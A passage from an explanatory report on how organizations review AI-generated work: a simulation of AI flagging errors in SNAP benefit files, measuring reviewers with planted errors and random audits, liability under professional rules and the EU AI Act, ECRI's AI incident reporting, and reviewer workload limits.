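- AI flags: a language model reads every file and points out specific discrepancies, and staff check only those.
- Combined: staff check the AI's flags first, starting with the riskiest households, then search the files that have no flags.

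In the data, 26 states and Washington, D.C. started at or above the 6 per cent threshold.

| Method | Brought below 6%, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| AI flags only | 19 |
| Risk scores only | 25 |
| Combined | 26 |

These results come from a simulation in which no AI system read a real case file. Chohlas-Wood took errors auditors had found in 2024 and assumed that AI would flag 80 per cent of those visible in the documents, and that 80 per cent of its flags would be right.

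The AI-only method did worst because some errors leave no trace in the file, such as wages from a job the applicant never mentioned. In Massachusetts, it ran out of errors it could detect before the state reached the target. The result depends heavily on which errors AI is assumed to be able to detect. The AI-only method succeeded in 14 of the 27 places under narrower assumptions and in all 27 under broader ones.

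Where both the risk scores and the combined method reached the target, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much staff time. The assumptions explain part of that gap. Checking a flag takes 5 minutes, so staff can check 12 in an hour. About ten of those are real errors, and staff correct about eight. An ordinary search takes 10 minutes for each part of a file. Many parts contain no errors, and when one does, the search succeeds only half the time. Chohlas-Wood varied these assumptions one at a time, and the combined method still took less staff time in most places.

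Real AI flags may turn out to be less accurate, but reviewers should still spend part of their checking time on unflagged items. A pharmacist who reads only the orders that an AI model flags will miss an unflagged order that looks consistent but uses another child's weight.

### Measuring whether review works

An organization can find out how many errors its reviewers miss by planting errors in the work they check and by auditing work they have already accepted. Counting approvals shows only how busy the reviewers are.

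A planted error must never reach a patient or a client. The safest method is to put altered copies of finished work in a separate test queue. If the test has to run in the ordinary queue, someone who isn't reviewing should keep a list of the altered items, and the software should block those items from release whatever the reviewer decides. Reviewers should know that these tests happen, but not when.

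The planted errors should include omissions and vary in difficulty, because a test with only easy errors would make the review look better than it is. In Lijo's experiment, one kind of error put another company's figure in the draft, so the same number appeared twice. When the AI reviewer could make at least one look-up, it caught 89 per cent of these errors but only 44 to 67 per cent of the other kinds.

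Auditing accepted items shows which real errors get through. SNAP does this thoroughly. Each month, state staff draw a random sample of households that receive benefits. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new information, so they can discover, for example, a job the applicant never mentioned. A smaller organization could pick 20 accepted items at random each month and give them, with the original records, to someone who has not seen them before.

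A run of clean audits supports only a limited claim. If *n* random audits find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That gives the number of clean audits an organization needs before it can reasonably skip the review:

| Highest error rate it would accept | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 60 |
| 1% | About 300 |
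| 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |

In Lijo's study, the AI model made no errors of its own in drafting 140 briefs, so its error rate was probably below 2.1 per cent. Since the break-even rate was 4.5 per cent, a firm with those costs could have stopped reviewing that kind of brief. The last two rows of the table show why a hospital can hardly ever reach the same conclusion about a drug that kills in overdose.

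Reviewers should also record each time they override the AI tool and each near miss, meaning an error caught before it did harm. A useful entry gives the tool's figure, the final figure, the reason for the change, the tool's version and how the reviewer noticed the problem. If corrections become rarer, either the tool has improved or the reviewers have stopped checking. Planted errors help distinguish the two, because a reviewer who catches most of them is evidently still checking.

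These measurements apply only to one version of the tool. When the provider changes the model, the department should restart its count of clean audits and repeat both the planted-error test and its original tests of the tool. A new model may make fewer errors, but ones that are harder to spot.

Someone also needs the power to act on the results. Marcus Schabacker, head of the US patient safety organization ECRI, urged hospitals to decide how they will detect failures in an AI device and who can take it offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help develop a method of evaluating such devices once they are in use.

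### Who answers for an error

When a wrong figure causes harm, the professional who signed it, the employer and the tool's maker may share responsibility. How a court divides it depends on the country, the contracts and the facts.

Professional bodies generally hold the person who signs the work responsible. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, tells them they are responsible for the decisions they make when they use AI. For US lawyers, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses an AI tool to summarize a large set of contracts does not necessarily have to read every contract if they have already compared the tool's summaries of a smaller set with the contracts and found them accurate.

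The employer controls things that the professional can't, such as which tool to use and how many items to review in a day. ECRI's *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma* recommends setting clear policies on how staff may use AI and recording when AI informed a diagnosis. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* (2026) also recommends governance committees, training and regular audits of the tools. An employer that has done none of this has weak grounds for blaming the professional who signed the work.

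In the European Union, the tool's maker will also have duties under the AI Act if the law classes the system as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the maker to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that match its risks. The people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
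- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

For systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. The rule has exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

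None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets new start dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, which include employment, education and access to essential services
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices

The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Systems in use before the new dates are mostly exempt from the rules unless their makers significantly change the design, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A general chatbot that an engineer uses to estimate tonnes of stone is probably not a high-risk system.

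The duty to keep people aware of automation bias may not achieve much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on makers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The physicians who followed the errors planted in ChatGPT's advice had all taken a course on AI. Employers also used to be legally required to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to support staff in developing that knowledge.

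### Reporting errors outside the organization

An organization that collects reports from many hospitals can recognise a pattern in AI errors that a single hospital may see once and treat as bad luck. On August 25, 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that its Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports on medical devices since 1972, would also take reports of errors and near misses involving AI tools. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI's specialists investigate each case and tell the person who reported it what they found. If they identify a safety risk, they send a hazard report to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

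ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year:

- 31 per cent had come across an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading
- 34 per cent had not
- 35 per cent were unsure

Nine per cent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. A small survey like this can't show how often AI tools make errors. But a third of the people in charge of safety didn't know whether they had seen one, which is worrying because people can't report errors they haven't recognised.

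A culture of blame in healthcare also discourages staff from reporting incidents, according to ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access, and surge in preventable* (2026). Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI’s Patient Safety Challenge List* reports that ECRI, in its advice on AI, recommends what safety specialists call a just culture, in which staff can speak up about a tool and managers investigate their concerns.

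The European Commission has drafted guidance on reporting serious AI incidents under the AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's account of the timeline, the Commission has not published the final version.

### A reviewer without time or authority

A manager can name a reviewer without giving that person enough time to review or the power to refuse. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) calls this reviewer a "moral crumple zone", a term borrowed from the researcher Elish. The reviewer takes the blame for a system they can't really control, much as the front of a car crumples to absorb the force of a crash.

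Naito reduces the problem to a multiplication. Review is real only if the number of items times the minutes each one needs fits within the time available. Suppose an office sends a reviewer 300 AI drafts a day and each needs 4 minutes:

300 × 4 minutes = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours

In a seven-hour day, the reviewer can read 105 drafts properly. Signing all 300 leaves 84 seconds for each. Research on patent examiners, cited by Naito, suggests that having less time makes reviews worse. Examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

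One reply is that having no named reviewer is worse. In the Gimli Glider incident, nobody was responsible for the fuel calculation. This is a good reason to name someone, but naming a reviewer doesn't give that person more time to check.

Employers can also hire more reviewers. Naito calculates that if the work grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the staff delays overload by only 2.6 years, and therefore proposes limiting incoming work. That argument is theoretical and concerns fields such as patents and court filings, where anyone can submit more. A hospital's caseload grows much more slowly, so hiring may be enough there.

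Better AI doesn't necessarily leave fewer errors to find. If the error rate halves while the number of drafts triples, the number of errors rises by half. Naito also rejects using AI to check AI, because someone then has to verify the checker. This objection seems too strong, since planted errors and audits can measure how well a checking model works, and a good one can reduce the time a person spends on each item. But the model can't decide what to do with a doubtful dose, so a person with the authority to decide is still needed.

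The objection is convincing against an employer that names a reviewer and does nothing else. An employer can answer it by putting three commitments in writing: the most items a reviewer will get in a shift, the reviewer's right to hold any item without permission, and which manager will deal with the backlog. Drafts over the limit then wait, or the office produces fewer of them. If an error still gets through, the investigation should begin with how much time the reviewer had. A manager who sent one person 300 drafts in a seven-hour day should share responsibility for the error.
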